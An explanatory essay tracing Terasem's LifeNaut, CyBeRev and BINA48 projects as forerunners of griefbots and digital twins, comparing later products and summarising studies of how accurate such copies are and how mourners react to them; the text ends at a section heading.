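# Terasem's LifeNaut and BINA48 as precursors of griefbots and digital twins

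## What Terasem built: LifeNaut, CyBeRev and BINA48

Terasem is a group of American organisations that Martine and Bina Rothblatt, a married couple, set up in the 2000s to pursue a form of life after death through computing. Volunteers stored photographs, writings and questionnaire answers on its two websites, LifeNaut and CyBeRev, in the hope that future software would turn those records into conscious copies of them. Terasem also commissioned BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on Bina Rothblatt. These projects now often appear as ancestors in accounts of griefbots (programs that talk in the manner of a particular dead person) and digital twins (software models of a particular person, usually living).

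Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer by training, founded Sirius Satellite Radio and later led the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Terasem says Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels inspired the couple, and the movement's name combines words for earth and seed. Its creed holds that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Terasem Movement, Inc., in Florida, funded CyBeRev. The Terasem Movement Foundation, founded in 2004 and based in rural Vermont, ran LifeNaut and looked after the robot. A third body, Terasem Movement Transreligion, publishes the group's journal. The Florida organisation joined the Vermont one in April 2021, according to Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*.

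### Data now, software later

The Foundation exists to investigate two hypotheses, which Streaming Museum's *Meet Humanoid Robot Bina48, created with the mindfile of a human* (2014) gives in full. The first is that sufficiently detailed data about a person, combined with future "consciousness software", may produce a conscious analog of that person. The second is that such an analog could be placed in a biological or nanotechnological body and have experiences comparable to those of anyone born in the usual way.

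Terasem calls the stored data about one person a *mindfile*. It includes videos, photos, writings, questionnaire answers and chat logs. *Mindware* is Terasem's name for future software that would turn a mindfile into a *mindclone*, a conscious copy of the person.

Only mindfiles exist so far, but Rothblatt (2008) sketched how mindware might be developed. Developers would give a candidate program the mindfile of someone who has consented. The program extracts what Rothblatt called "consciousness settings" from the file, adjusts its parameters to match them, and merges with the file into an operating system unique to that person. The developers then look for signs of autonomy. If they find none, they revise the program and begin again. Once they find some, they meet the new entity's needs, such as access to information and communication, and prepare it for a trial in which psychologists would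 judge whether it is a continuation of the original person.

The scheme depends on the extraction step, which Rothblatt treated as an open question. The experiment was to find out whether consciousness is already latent in psychometric data and needs only the right software to bring it out. In the meantime, Terasem could collect the data and connect it to the chatbots then available.

### LifeNaut as its users met it

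Sources disagree about when LifeNaut began. Streaming Museum says testing of the first hypothesis was under way in 2006, and the Vermont newspaper Seven Days later gave that year for the launch. An older, undated Seven Days article says the site launched "last summer". Bruce Duncan, the Foundation's managing director, was 53 when that article appeared and 57 in mid-2012, so it dates from about 2008. Publicity for the site was circulating by January 2008, when a blogger quoted it in First Things' *marketing transhumanism* (2008). Most likely, work began in 2006 and the public site opened in the summer of 2007. That also fits a July 2007 lecture in which Rothblatt described the mindfile experiment.

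A journalist went through the procedure for New Scientist's *Immortal avatars* (2010). She began by uploading an expressionless, face-on photograph of herself, which the software animated to speak, wink and blink. Next she rated about 480 statements, such as "I like to please others", by how accurately they described her. She then had to upload diary entries, photographs and video, tagged with places, dates and keywords, to give her avatar something like memories. Finally she spent hours talking with other LifeNaut avatars, so that her own could learn how she greeted people and answered questions, and what she liked and disliked.

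The conversation ran on a version of Jabberwacky, a chatbot by Rollo Carpenter of the British company Icogno. Jabberwacky used patterns shared across its conversations with millions of people since 1997 to find a reply that fit what the user had just said, whereas many chatbots of the period relied on set phrases triggered by keywords. LifeNaut added a search of the mindfile, so that a question about the owner could bring up something from the owner's profile. The 2008 publicity promised inference from tagged photographs and videos as a later feature.

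Owners added only a few hundred ratings and some hours of chat to millions of strangers' conversations, so much of what an avatar said probably had little to do with its owner. Carpenter acknowledged the problem, telling New Scientist that an avatar would probably need a lifetime's worth of conversation with its owner to become truly like them.

Terasem also beamed its volunteers' mindfiles into space by satellite link, and Duncan told Seven Days that no extraterrestrials had yet replied. For the second hypothesis, the Foundation started a Bio File programme in 2010, which offered to store a customer's DNA for a one-time charge of $99 for a collection kit. The DNA might one day be used to make a body to go with the mindfile. The programme had about 20 samples by early 2012, according to the Addison Independent's *Robot blurs biological boundaries* (2012).

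### CyBeRev and the Bainbridge questionnaires

CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival", required far more patience. Its chatbot was of the A.L.I.C.E. type, in which programmers write patterns by hand and attach a prepared reply to each. The main part of the site was a set of questionnaires by William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and a manager at the US National Science Foundation. Rothblatt said they contained over 100,000 questions. A Terasem employee told New Scientist that a user who spent an hour a day on them would need five years to finish. That is about 1,800 hours, at roughly a question a minute.

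Bainbridge based many of the statements on other people's words, as he and Matthew Stevenson, a LifeNaut developer, explained in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024). In 1998, when the National Geographic Society was planning an early online survey, he contributed a question that asked people to predict how the world would change over the next century. Nearly 20,000 people answered, and he extracted 2,000 distinct predictions from their responses. Statements about beliefs came from sociology publications and from the written comments of about 4,000 people in a follow-up survey. Statements about experiences came mostly from 1,025 respondents, many of them members of an international religious group, who had described what they did the previous day or what had recently made them happy or unhappy.

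With a list of this kind, users respond to many items that would never have occurred to them, whereas a diary holds only what its writer thought worth recording. Because every user responds to the same items, researchers can also compare their answers.

Users rated each statement in two ways. Rothblatt described the ratings as agreement and importance, each on a scale from −5 to +5. Those labels fit the statements about beliefs, where users rated how true a statement was and how much it mattered to them. For predictions, users rated how likely an event was and how good or bad its effects would be. Stevenson and Bainbridge give a different scale, with eight points from −4 to +4 and no zero. Their version is the better evidence because they had the site's data and published a picture of its answer screen.

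On that screen, the user answered both questions with one click in an eight-by-eight grid. When Stevenson and Bainbridge reviewed the data, they found that answers clustered in the four corners. Many users had treated the grid as if it had only sixteen cells, or even four, which they attributed to decision fatigue. A choice among 64 cells can carry up to six bits of information, but a choice among four can carry at most two. A long CyBeRev record could therefore hold much less information about a person than its length suggests.

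### How many people took part

The published usage figures count different things. When Seven Days visited in about 2008, LifeNaut had about 7,000 registered users, of whom about 200, or 3%, had made an avatar from their mindfile. In August 2011 each of the two sites had about 500 research participants. Six months later the Addison Independent reported that LifeNaut had more than 20,000 users, all of whom had created a mindfile with a talking avatar. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures unless the newspaper was counting accounts. The later Seven Days article reported that more than 45,000 people had submitted biographical material, which could mean anything from a single photograph to years of diaries. If the early proportions held, probably hundreds or a few thousand people built up a substantial mindfile, but nobody has published a count.

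### BINA48

Martine Rothblatt met David Hanson, the founder of the humanoid-robot maker Hanson Robotics, by chance at a conference on transhumanism and asked him to build a robot replica of Bina. The Addison Independent dated the commission to 2008, but GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011) reported that Hanson's staff had been interviewing Bina Rothblatt since 2007, which makes the earlier year more credible. According to the same article, the number in the robot's name is Bina's age when work started. Terasem also used the name for a fictitious defendant in a mock trial it staged in December 2007. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* opens a discussion of legal personhood with that trial. Hanson Robotics released the finished robot in 2010. Kavner (2012), in *‘You, Robot’*, put its price at $125,000.

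BINA48 is a head and shoulders on a frame. The builders laser-scanned Bina Rothblatt's features and covered the mechanism in Frubber, Hanson's patented rubbery skin. Thirty-two motors under the skin produce 64 facial gestures. The eyes contain two video cameras, and face-recognition software identifies frequent visitors. A microphone picks up speech, which the early version turned into text with Dragon, an off-the-shelf dictation program. Each new speaker first had to train the program to recognize their voice.

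From there the text went to software that, by Kavner's account, had three sources of replies. A chatbot handled greetings and small talk, and an information component held encyclopedic facts. The third source drew on transcripts of the interviews with Bina Rothblatt, which formed the robot's mindfile and included an account of how her brother changed after the Vietnam War. The three competed to supply each reply, with uneven results. A stray detail from Bina's life could interrupt a factual answer, and sometimes the robot responded with small talk instead.

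Duncan told the Addison Independent that people had written everything the robot could say, and that it only selected from these lines during a conversation. So BINA48 in these years retrieved Bina's words, along with some that were not hers, but could not compose new ones in her manner. When GQ's reporter doubted that the robot's favourite book was really Bina's, Duncan confirmed that Hanson's staff had also helped shape its personality.

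It is uncertain how much material from Bina Rothblatt went into BINA48. Kavner reported that Duncan conducted over 20 hours of video interviews with both Rothblatts. Hanson Robotics, which made the robot, says on its page *Bina* that more than 100 hours were spent compiling her memories, feelings and beliefs. These figures could both be true if the larger one includes sessions held by Hanson's staff or the time they spent preparing the material, but that is a guess. Even 100 hours is about a twentieth of the time CyBeRev asked of a volunteer.

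Hanson Robotics also credits BINA48 with a processing speed of 48 exaflops and a memory of 48 exabytes. An exaflop is a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 petaflops, or 0.0026 exaflops, so BINA48 would have been some 18,000 times faster. No supercomputer passed one exaflop on the standard benchmark until the American machine Frontier did so in 2022. Kavner found the robot plugged into a desktop computer. The figures cannot describe the hardware, and the repeated 48 suggests that someone took them from the robot's name.

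### The projects since 2024

In 2024 Duncan and Stevenson merged CyBeRev into LifeNaut. The combined site offers four revised Bainbridge questionnaires of 500 statements each, on the year 2100, beliefs, experiences and the self, a small fraction of what CyBeRev once advertised. It also offers two tests of the "Big Five" personality traits, with 120 and 486 questions. The longer one may well be what New Scientist's reporter worked through in 2010. Users now give their two ratings separately, on nine-point scales with a neutral zero. Stevenson and Bainbridge expect this change to reduce fatigue but had not tested it when they wrote.

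Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it, have given Terasem more powerful technology than the old chatbots. Stevenson and Bainbridge describe an experiment in which they uploaded a selection of predictions to ChatGPT, such as those a respondent had rated extremely positive, and asked it questions about them. They consider chatbots "a reasonable means for emulating the person documented in a mindfile", or nearly so, and call for serious research. Talking Galleries' profile *Bina48*, which must date from 2024 or later because it mentions a 2024 documentary, lists "large language model integration" among BINA48's current technology but doesn't say when it was added.

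Terasem itself does not consider any of this mindware. Ruben Novoa, an Argentinian neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem Movement Transreligion, wrote in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) that "no true MindWare currently exists". He sees a possible route in joining a large language model to ACT-R, a computer model of human thought from Carnegie Mellon University. He recommends that people who want to start a mindfile now use a digital diary, the Bainbridge questionnaires, contributions from friends and family, and short clips of everyday behaviour, which he thinks reveal more than holiday footage. In his experience, twenty minutes a day for five years should be enough for a strong file. That is about 600 hours, a third of what CyBeRev's questionnaires alone would have taken.

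Terasem still holds online colloquia, and not every speaker accepts its first hypothesis. At the December 2025 colloquium, summarized in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), the philosopher David Pearce argued that ordinary digital computers have no known means of binding many small events into one unified experience. On that view, even a complete emulation of a brain on such a computer would not be a conscious person. If Pearce is right, a fuller mindfile or a better language model would bring Terasem no closer to a mindclone on the kind of computer it has always had in mind.

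## Product histories: what the later systems share with Terasem's

### Who draws the line of descent

In *Automating Digital Afterlives*, Fordyce, Nansen and colleagues group Terasem's BINA48 with later projects. They sort services for the dead into four classes. In the simplest, a living surrogate runs the dead person's social media account. Automated services send messages that the person wrote in advance, and algorithmic ones replay or remix old material. "Artificially intelligent" services use a person's data to hold new conversations. Examples of this class are BINA48, the startup Eternime, and a chatbot made from the messages of Roman Mazurenko, a young entrepreneur who died in Moscow in 2015.

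Caccamo's French-language study *Eternime ou simuler les morts par le biais d'agents conversationnels « intelligents »* (2021) also lists LifeNaut among projects similar to Eternime, as does a student essay by Brosson (2022).

Other histories start later and leave Terasem out. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) opens its account of AI afterlives with the Mazurenko bot and "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil built from his late father's writings. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) dates the first prototypes to the mid-2010s. In *Chatting With the Dead*, the philosopher Davide Sisto cites Martine Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human* but mentions neither LifeNaut nor BINA48.

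Calling Terasem a precursor can mean that it came earlier, that later systems resemble it, or that it influenced them. The first claim is easy to support. LifeNaut's public site probably opened in 2007, and BINA48 was finished in 2010. According to Salvo's *From Me to Eternity*, a service called Virtual Eternity launched in 2010 and the social network Eter9 in 2015. Eternime dates from 2014 and the Mazurenko bot from 2016. The idea is older than any of them. Fordyce and colleagues quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 imagined a portable computer that studies its owner for life and then takes over in a mechanical body.

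Resemblance is harder to judge. *Automating Digital Afterlives* puts Terasem's work in the same class as later systems, but that doesn't establish that they are alike. The class is defined as systems that produce new content from a dead person's data. The early BINA48 doesn't meet this definition, because Bina Rothblatt was alive when Hanson Robotics built the robot, and it selected from lines that people had written. Fordyce and colleagues also confuse the LifeNaut website with the robot, describing LifeNaut in a footnote as a project to build robot heads. They say that the class stands out for the persistence and reanimation its branding implies, so it groups systems partly by what their makers promised.

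### Eternime

Marius Ursache, a Romanian entrepreneur, developed Eternime in January 2014 during an entrepreneurship course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team of one engineer and several entrepreneurs had just met. Ursache's slogan was that people would be able to "Skype" with the dead. The New Yorker (2014) described the planned product as a 3-D avatar that would look and sound like its owner, draw on a database of information, and improve through daily conversation.

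Ursache told CBS News that about 3,000 people signed up in the first four days (*Eternime wants you to live forever as a digital "ghost"*). One of them, a man with terminal cancer, wrote in an email that this was his last chance to leave something behind for friends and family. The email persuaded Ursache to commit to the project. The waiting list eventually passed 46,000, by the company's count.

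Hardly any of these people ever used it. Caccamo describes three prototypes. The first was a website where people recorded memories on video; about thirty people tested it, and it failed. The second connected to Facebook and added a chatbot, which recited text from a database. The third was a phone app that logged its owner's movements and activities hour by hour. Ursache told CBS News in about 2017 that a private test was under way and that feedback was positive, but Caccamo writes that no version went on sale or could be tried outside Ursache's laboratory. Both accounts can be true only if the testers were a small group close to the company. The project has been on hold since 2020.

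Eternime was the later system most like LifeNaut. A living owner would build up a record, train an avatar by talking to it, and wait for better technology. Ursache wrote that no cable yet existed for uploading a personality or, perhaps one day, a consciousness, so people would have to do it a little at a time. He said ten minutes a day would add up to thousands of hours, though at that rate the first thousand would take more than sixteen years.

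### The Mazurenko bot and Replika

Mazurenko died on 28 November 2015, when a car hit him. His friend Eugenia Kuyda ran a company that was building Luka, a messaging app that imitated human dialogue. She had exchanged thousands of text messages with him since 2008, and she asked his friends and relatives for theirs. She and her colleagues removed the messages that were too personal and used the several thousand that remained to train a neural network. Her company released the resulting bot to the public. Sisto reports that when an acquaintance asked it whether God and the soul exist, it said no and added, "Only sadness." Mazurenko's friends and family had mixed reactions to the bot.

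In Morris and Brubaker's terms, this was a *third-party* copy, because someone other than Mazurenko commissioned it. A LifeNaut avatar is a *first-party* copy, because its subject commissions it. Mazurenko's copy drew on messages he wrote to particular friends for everyday purposes, while Terasem's volunteers described themselves for an unknown future reader.

Kuyda's company launched Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2017. Accounts conflict on how Replika relates to the Mazurenko bot. Spitale and Germani write that the bot's code "allegedly" became the foundation of Replika. Kuyda told KALW's *The business of never letting go* (2025) that the bot was a personal project, built with some of the company's technology. She had noticed that people who talked to it became open and vulnerable, which gave her the idea for a new product. But she said Replika "was always an AI friend", not a platform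 for recreating other people.

Her account is good evidence for where the idea came from, but it doesn't settle the question about the code. The word "always" is doubtful. Sisto describes the early Replika as part diary, part assistant, which asked its users questions and gradually learned to mimic their personalities. That version was closer to LifeNaut than the Mazurenko bot was, because living people trained copies of themselves by chatting with it. Replika has since moved away from copying anyone, although some users still give their companion the backstory of someone they have lost.

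### Dadbot and HereAfter AI

The American journalist James Vlahos learned in April 2016 that his father, John, had lung cancer. He recorded twelve 90-minute interviews with him for a commemorative book, and the transcripts came to 91,970 words. Vlahos then read about two Google researchers who had trained a chatbot on some 26 million lines of film dialogue, and decided to make something interactive instead. He used PullString, a program for scripting conversations with fictional characters such as talking toys. He finished a version of what he called the Dadbot before his father died in 2017.

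PullString works from a flowchart in which the author decides which kinds of question lead to which reply. When Vlahos asked the Dadbot where it was, it replied that it supposed it existed on a server in San Francisco. His father is unlikely to have said this in an oral history, so Vlahos presumably wrote the line himself, much as Hanson's staff had helped to shape BINA48's personality. Both projects also began with roughly twenty hours of interviews (by the lower of the two estimates for BINA48), and both systems replied by selecting prepared lines. Fordyce and colleagues nevertheless classify the Dadbot as algorithmic and BINA48 as artificially intelligent.

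In 2019 Vlahos turned the idea into a business, HereAfter AI. An automated interviewer asks the customer hundreds of questions about their life and records the answers. Relatives later ask the app questions by voice. Hansen (2024), in *In the End We Become Our Avatars*, writes that the app uses AI rather than pre-recorded responses. But according to the company's help page, *How does HereAfter work?*, relatives hear memories in the person's "actual voice". In its example, a question about an earliest memory brings up a recorded story and a photograph. The company is the better source on this point, at least for the standard service.

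HereAfter AI was selling for $199 in May 2025, when Clarke (2025) wrote about it in *You and I are gonna live for ever ... as avatars, at least*. It is uncertain whether it was still operating in late 2026.

### Copies built on large language models

Project December, which the game designer Jason Rohrer released in 2020, needed no interviews. For five dollars, a user wrote a short description of a character and supplied a sample of text in that character's style. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote the replies. Henrickson (2023) explains in *Chatting with the dead* that Rohrer knew GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts, so he limited it to a few sentences at a time so that the user's messages would keep the conversation coherent.

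Rohrer had not designed Project December for mourners. It became known as a griefbot in 2021, when the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, had used it to imitate his fiancée Jessica, who had died eight years earlier. OpenAI cut off the project's access to GPT-3, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without explicit consent. Project December later switched to its own models, added a questionnaire about the dead person's character, and began advertising that it could "simulate the dead". It was still selling conversations in 2024.

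More companies followed. For *Synthetic afterlives* (2025), Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tried four services as a user would: You, Only Virtual; Séance AI; Almaya; and HereAfter AI. Prices vary widely. Some Chinese companies charge 20 yuan, about three dollars, to turn a photograph into a moving, speaking avatar. The South Korean company DeepBrain AI films a living customer for about seven hours and charges up to $50,000, according to MyJoyOnline.

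Similar technology can copy people who don't expect to die soon. Hossein Rahnama, whose Augmented Eternity project began at MIT in 2016, worked on an avatar of a living chief executive that might advise the company after the executive's death, as Humphries reported in *Digital immortality*. Morris and Brubaker expect many copies to start as assistants, doing tasks such as answering routine email, and to become ghosts when their owners die.

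Robert LoCascio launched the startup Eternos in 2024 to preserve people's voices and life stories for their families. Its first client, Michael Bommer, was terminally ill and spent 25 hours talking about his life and views. According to Fortune (2024), Eternos built his digital copy by combining its own model with large language models from other companies. The American Bazaar reported that LoCascio then found that most people who showed interest were not preparing for death and wanted something they could use immediately. In November 2025, Eternos became Uare.ai, which sells personal AI. *Eternos startup secures $10 million investment and rebrands as Uare.ai* (Sultanli, 2025) put its initial funding at $10.3 million.

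### Where the founders got the idea

If Terasem influenced these products, their founders might be expected to mention it. Ursache told CBS News that his idea was "not original" and that brain downloading and robot clones were old dreams. He also mentioned "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which a woman talks to a copy of her dead partner made from his online data. Sisto and Henrickson say the same episode inspired Kuyda. Vlahos started from the Google experiment and PullString, which he had already written about as a journalist. Rohrer came to Project December through literary games he played with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

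None of these explanations mentions Terasem. This is only weak evidence against influence, because founders don't list everything they have read, and the press had covered BINA48 widely by 2014. Ursache's "robot clones" could be an allusion to it. But there is no positive evidence of influence either. *Virtually Human*, the fullest statement of Rothblatt's programme, came out later in 2014 than Eternime. The only common source on record is *Black Mirror*.

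### One question, four engines

The engines behind these products can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a woman named Ana left this memory: "When I was nine, Paul and I took our uncle's rowing boat without asking, and it sank." Years later her granddaughter asks, "Did you ever get into trouble as a child?" The question and the memory share no important words, so the program needs another way to connect them.

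A chatbot with look-up, like LifeNaut's, searches Ana's file for words or tags that match the question. If she tagged the story "child" or "trouble", the program can find and print it. If she didn't, the program takes a stranger's reply to a similar question from its general stock of conversation, such as "No, I was always very good", and shows it to the granddaughter under Ana's name.

**Playback of recorded answers.** In this kind of system, an interviewer asked Ana about childhood mischief and recorded her telling the boat story. The software transcribes what the granddaughter says, finds the recording that fits best, and plays it, so she hears only Ana's own words. The software can still pick the wrong recording, such as a story about a parking fine, or find nothing suitable. If the granddaughter then asks what the uncle said, and Ana never recorded that, the system can't answer.

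**Network trained on messages.** Training uses many pairs of a message and Ana's actual reply, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make replies like hers more probable. The trained network then either writes a new reply word by word or ranks her old messages and picks the most likely one. Published descriptions of the Mazurenko bot don't make clear how much it did of each. Ana may have mentioned the boat only once, in a joke to Paul. A network that writes its own replies will probably have learned her jokes and spelling but not the event, and could answer "constantly, ask Paul", which sounds like her but may be false. A network that ranks old messages can send a sentence she wrote about something else.

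**Language model with retrieved passages and a cloned voice.** In a typical design, software divides Ana's material into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, so it can match "trouble" to "without asking". It gives the closest passages to a large language model with an instruction to answer as Ana. The model might write, "Oh yes! Paul and I sank our uncle's boat. I had to wash dishes for a month." A second model, trained on recordings of Ana, reads this aloud. The boat is in her file, but the language model added the dishwashing because a punishment fits the story, and a listener can't tell from the cloned voice which detail is invented.

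Project December's original version had no such search. If the user left the boat out of the short description and the sample text, the model could only have invented an answer.

### The systems compared

| System | Who commissions the copy | Is the person alive? | Data and effort | Engine | Stated purpose | Who pays | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeNaut and CyBeRev | The person | Yes | Questionnaires, media and chat; up to five years of daily work | Chatbot with look-up | Material for a future conscious copy | Terasem | Merged in 2024; active |
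| BINA48 | Martine Rothblatt | Yes | At least 20 hours of interviews | Selection of prepared lines; language model added later | Test of Terasem's first hypothesis | Terasem | Active in 2024 or later |
| Eternime | The person | Yes | Social media data and ten minutes a day | Chatbot reciting from a database (second prototype) | Conversation with descendants | Nobody; never on sale | On hold since 2020 |
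| Mazurenko bot | Kuyda | No | Several thousand existing messages | Network trained on messages | To keep talking to a friend | Kuyda and her company | Downloadable in 2021; now unclear |
| Replika | The user | Not now a copy of anyone | Ongoing chat | Neural network | Companionship | Users; free or about $70 a year | Active in late 2025 |
| Dadbot | Vlahos | Yes, until 2017 | 18 hours of interviews | Scripted flowchart | To preserve a father's memories | Vlahos | Private; led to HereAfter AI |
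| HereAfter AI | The person, or a relative as a gift | Yes, when recording | Spoken answers to interview questions | Playback | Sharing life stories | The buyer; relatives listen free | On sale in May 2025; now unclear |
| Project December | Usually a mourner | Usually not | A short description and sample text, or a questionnaire | Large language model | First any character, later "simulate the dead" | The user | On sale in 2024; now unclear |
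| Eternos, now Uare.ai | The person | Yes | 25 hours of talk for the first client | In-house and outside language models | First a legacy, now a personal AI | Customers and investors | Renamed in November 2025 |

### Data for later, conversation now

Terasem's volunteers store data for a future mindclone. Apart from Ursache's "maybe in the future", the later products do not aim to create a conscious copy. Their customers pay for a conversation, which has to be good enough with existing technology.

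This explains much of the difference in effort. Nobody knew what mindware would need, so CyBeRev asked for as much data as possible. Project December needed only a paragraph because GPT-3 had already learned how conversations go from other people's writing. Much of what such a copy says therefore comes from outside the person's own data, as it did with LifeNaut's avatars, though a language model uses that outside material far better.

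The contrast is only partial, since LifeNaut gave its users a talking avatar from the start, and a HereAfter AI customer may record stories that nobody asks to hear until decades later. Some companies sell no conversation at all. In South Korea, mourners can pay $390 for an AI video of a dead relative speaking (Kim, 2026, *AI "grief videos" turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea*).

Investors have reasons to prefer a product that people use every day. Wendy Liu, a former startup founder, told KALW that a venture capitalist would ask how a service that only replays existing videos and statements would make money. Eternime planned an avatar that would require years of recording and matter mainly after the user's death, and the product never reached the market. Eternos found a client for a legacy copy, but changed its business within about a year because most people wanted to use their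 copies while they were alive.

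## Tests and user studies: how close the copies come and what they do to mourners

### Terasem's proposed test

Rothblatt's 2008 sketch of mindware ended with a trial by psychologists, and *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (2012) turned that idea into a formal proposal. Psychologists would spend a year interviewing software built from one person's mindfile. They would then compare the interviews with the mindfile and judge whether the software had the same consciousness as that person. The null hypothesis is that the software does not have the same consciousness.

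The design is unblinded, so the psychologists would know they were talking to software and whose mind it was supposed to continue. A psychologist who doubts that machines can be conscious might rate it low whatever it said, and one who hopes to become a mindclone might rate it high. The proposal also has no exact threshold for success, so two panels could hear the same interviews and reach opposite verdicts. Rothblatt recognised this gap and recommended defining the endpoint more strictly.

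Rothblatt also admitted that the psychologists would be comparing the software with the person's records rather than the person. This seriously limits the test, because the software will lack any memory missing from the mindfile, and the comparison can't reveal the loss. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, similarly objected to mindfiles in general because people have many memories they never record.

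Rothblatt thought a mindfile could be enough anyway, because personality comes down to a fairly small number of traits and people remember only a small part of what happens to them. The argument about traits depends on the number of possible combinations. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have about 8.6 billion possible sets of answers, which is more than the number of people alive. If the answers were independent and evenly split, more than half of all people would still share their set with someone else, but about 70 questions would very probably give everyone a different one, and CyBeRev had thousands. But a fingerprint can also tell people apart, and it reveals nothing about what they think or remember. If people remember so little, a lifetime's memories might fit in a file, but someone still has to put the right ones there, and a volunteer could rate every one of Bainbridge's predictions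 about the year 2100 without mentioning a brother.

Nobody has been able to run the test, because there is no mindware to interview.

### Early trials of LifeNaut and BINA48

Linda Geddes, a reporter who built a LifeNaut avatar for New Scientist in 2010, asked her husband to judge how realistic it was. After a short chat, he told her that its answers about politics, food and sport were nonsense. It also understated her age and said it was depressed. Rollo Carpenter, whose chatbot powered the avatar, had claimed only that such a replica might persuade people "for a few moments" that part of the person was in it, and her husband's report doesn't suggest that it did.

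Amy Harmon interviewed BINA48 for The New York Times in the same year and found it rarely coherent. Her interview is better evidence about whether the robot could hold a conversation than about whether it resembled Bina Rothblatt, since a visiting reporter can't judge likeness the way a spouse can. Both trials were single cases with one judge, who knew what they were talking to. They show that the systems often failed at ordinary conversation, but they don't establish the failure rate or whether another owner's avatar would have done better.

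In the same period, researchers at two American universities studied appearance and movement more systematically while building an avatar of Alexander Schwarzkopf, a former director at the US National Science Foundation. They showed about 1,000 students videos and photographs of him alongside prototypes of the avatar and asked for feedback. According to New Scientist, they concluded that a person's distinctive movements, such as how they cock their head or arch an eyebrow, matter more than a lifelike image.

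### Digital twins against their originals

Large language models made it practical to build copies of many living people and check each copy against its original. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person, including items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

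The second round matters because people don't always give the same answers twice. Participants repeated about 81% of their own survey answers, while the copies matched about 69%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.85, the source of the common claim that the copies were 85% accurate. On the same kind of scale, the copies scored 0.80 for personality traits and 0.66 for behaviour in economic games. Copies that had only demographic facts, such as age, sex and political views, still scored 0.71 on the survey, so most of the score didn't depend on the interview.

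Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a larger set of twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), using 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. On questions withheld from the twins, their answers were right about 72% of the time, compared with 82% for people asked the same questions again. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and others, tested these twins on new material in 19 studies. Their accuracy was about 75%, but the correlation between their answers and those of their originals averaged only about 0.2. Twins given only demographic information were just as accurate, though the detailed personal data improved the correlation.

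The two measures can diverge because people often give similar answers. If 80 out of 100 people say yes to a question, a program that says yes for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't identify any of the 20 who said no. Correlation measures how closely the differences between twins' answers match the differences between the people they copy. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins therefore captured rather little of what distinguished each person from other Americans, even though they reproduced Americans' general pattern of answers well.

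Even a perfect score would leave much untested, because a survey supplies both the topic and the possible answers, whereas in conversation a person chooses what to bring up and how to put it. Survey questions also cover matters on which everyone can have an opinion. They leave out personal events, such as what happened on a particular family holiday, which a relative is likely to ask a copy about.

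Researchers on the Synthetic Pasts project, who tried four commercial services as users, came closer to testing conversation because they talked to copies of themselves and so knew the originals well. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) reports that the copies could repeat the researchers' phrasing in a stiff, scripted way, and that some sounded cheerful even when the subject was death. The researchers had no scoring system and were not in mourning, so their trial can show the kinds of mistakes these services make but not how a bereaved customer would react to them.

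### A single session with a generative ghost

Two studies from 2026 asked bereaved people directly. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Colorado Boulder compared two styles of simulating the dead by having 16 people talk to a simulated relative or friend. A *reincarnation* speaks as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and a *representation* speaks about them ("Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip"). Each participant wrote a short description of the person, spent about 20 minutes with each version in random order, and was then interviewed.

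The participants typed into a Zoom chat. A researcher pasted each message into ChatGPT, running GPT-4, checked the reply, edited it lightly if necessary, and pasted it back into the chat. Participants knew the researcher was there. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

Most participants liked the experience, although one of the researchers told Metzger (2026), in *Artificial resurrection*, that the team had expected it to feel creepy, like an episode of *Black Mirror*. Participants generally found the reincarnation more vivid than the representation, and one said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. A few preferred the representation, including one who found it "less like impersonating" and the reincarnation "almost too real". Several participants addressed the representation as "grandma" or "grandpa" even though it had just introduced itself as someone else, but nobody treated the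 reincarnation as someone other than the person it portrayed.

Participants cared more about whether a reply sounded right than whether its facts were right. One man's simulated stepfather had the correct background but used a greeting the real one never would have, and after that the man "couldn't get back into it". A woman noticed Spanish endearments her grandmother didn't use, but decided to overlook them and carried on.

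Many worried about what continued use of such a system would do. Some feared becoming reliant on it themselves, but more often they worried about someone else. One woman thought her brother, who was still asking months later how the dead woman could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer.

These fears are predictions, since each person had only one session. The operator also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which a commercial product may not do. Ten of the 16 participants chose a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year, so the results may not apply to someone who has just lost a partner or a child. A smaller problem is that Manning and colleagues conclude that the relationship with the dead person largely determines how people judge a simulation, but are inconsistent about some of those relationships. The participant who spoke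 of closure had chosen her grandmother according to the list of participants, her mother according to one passage, and her sister according to another.

### A month or more with a simulation

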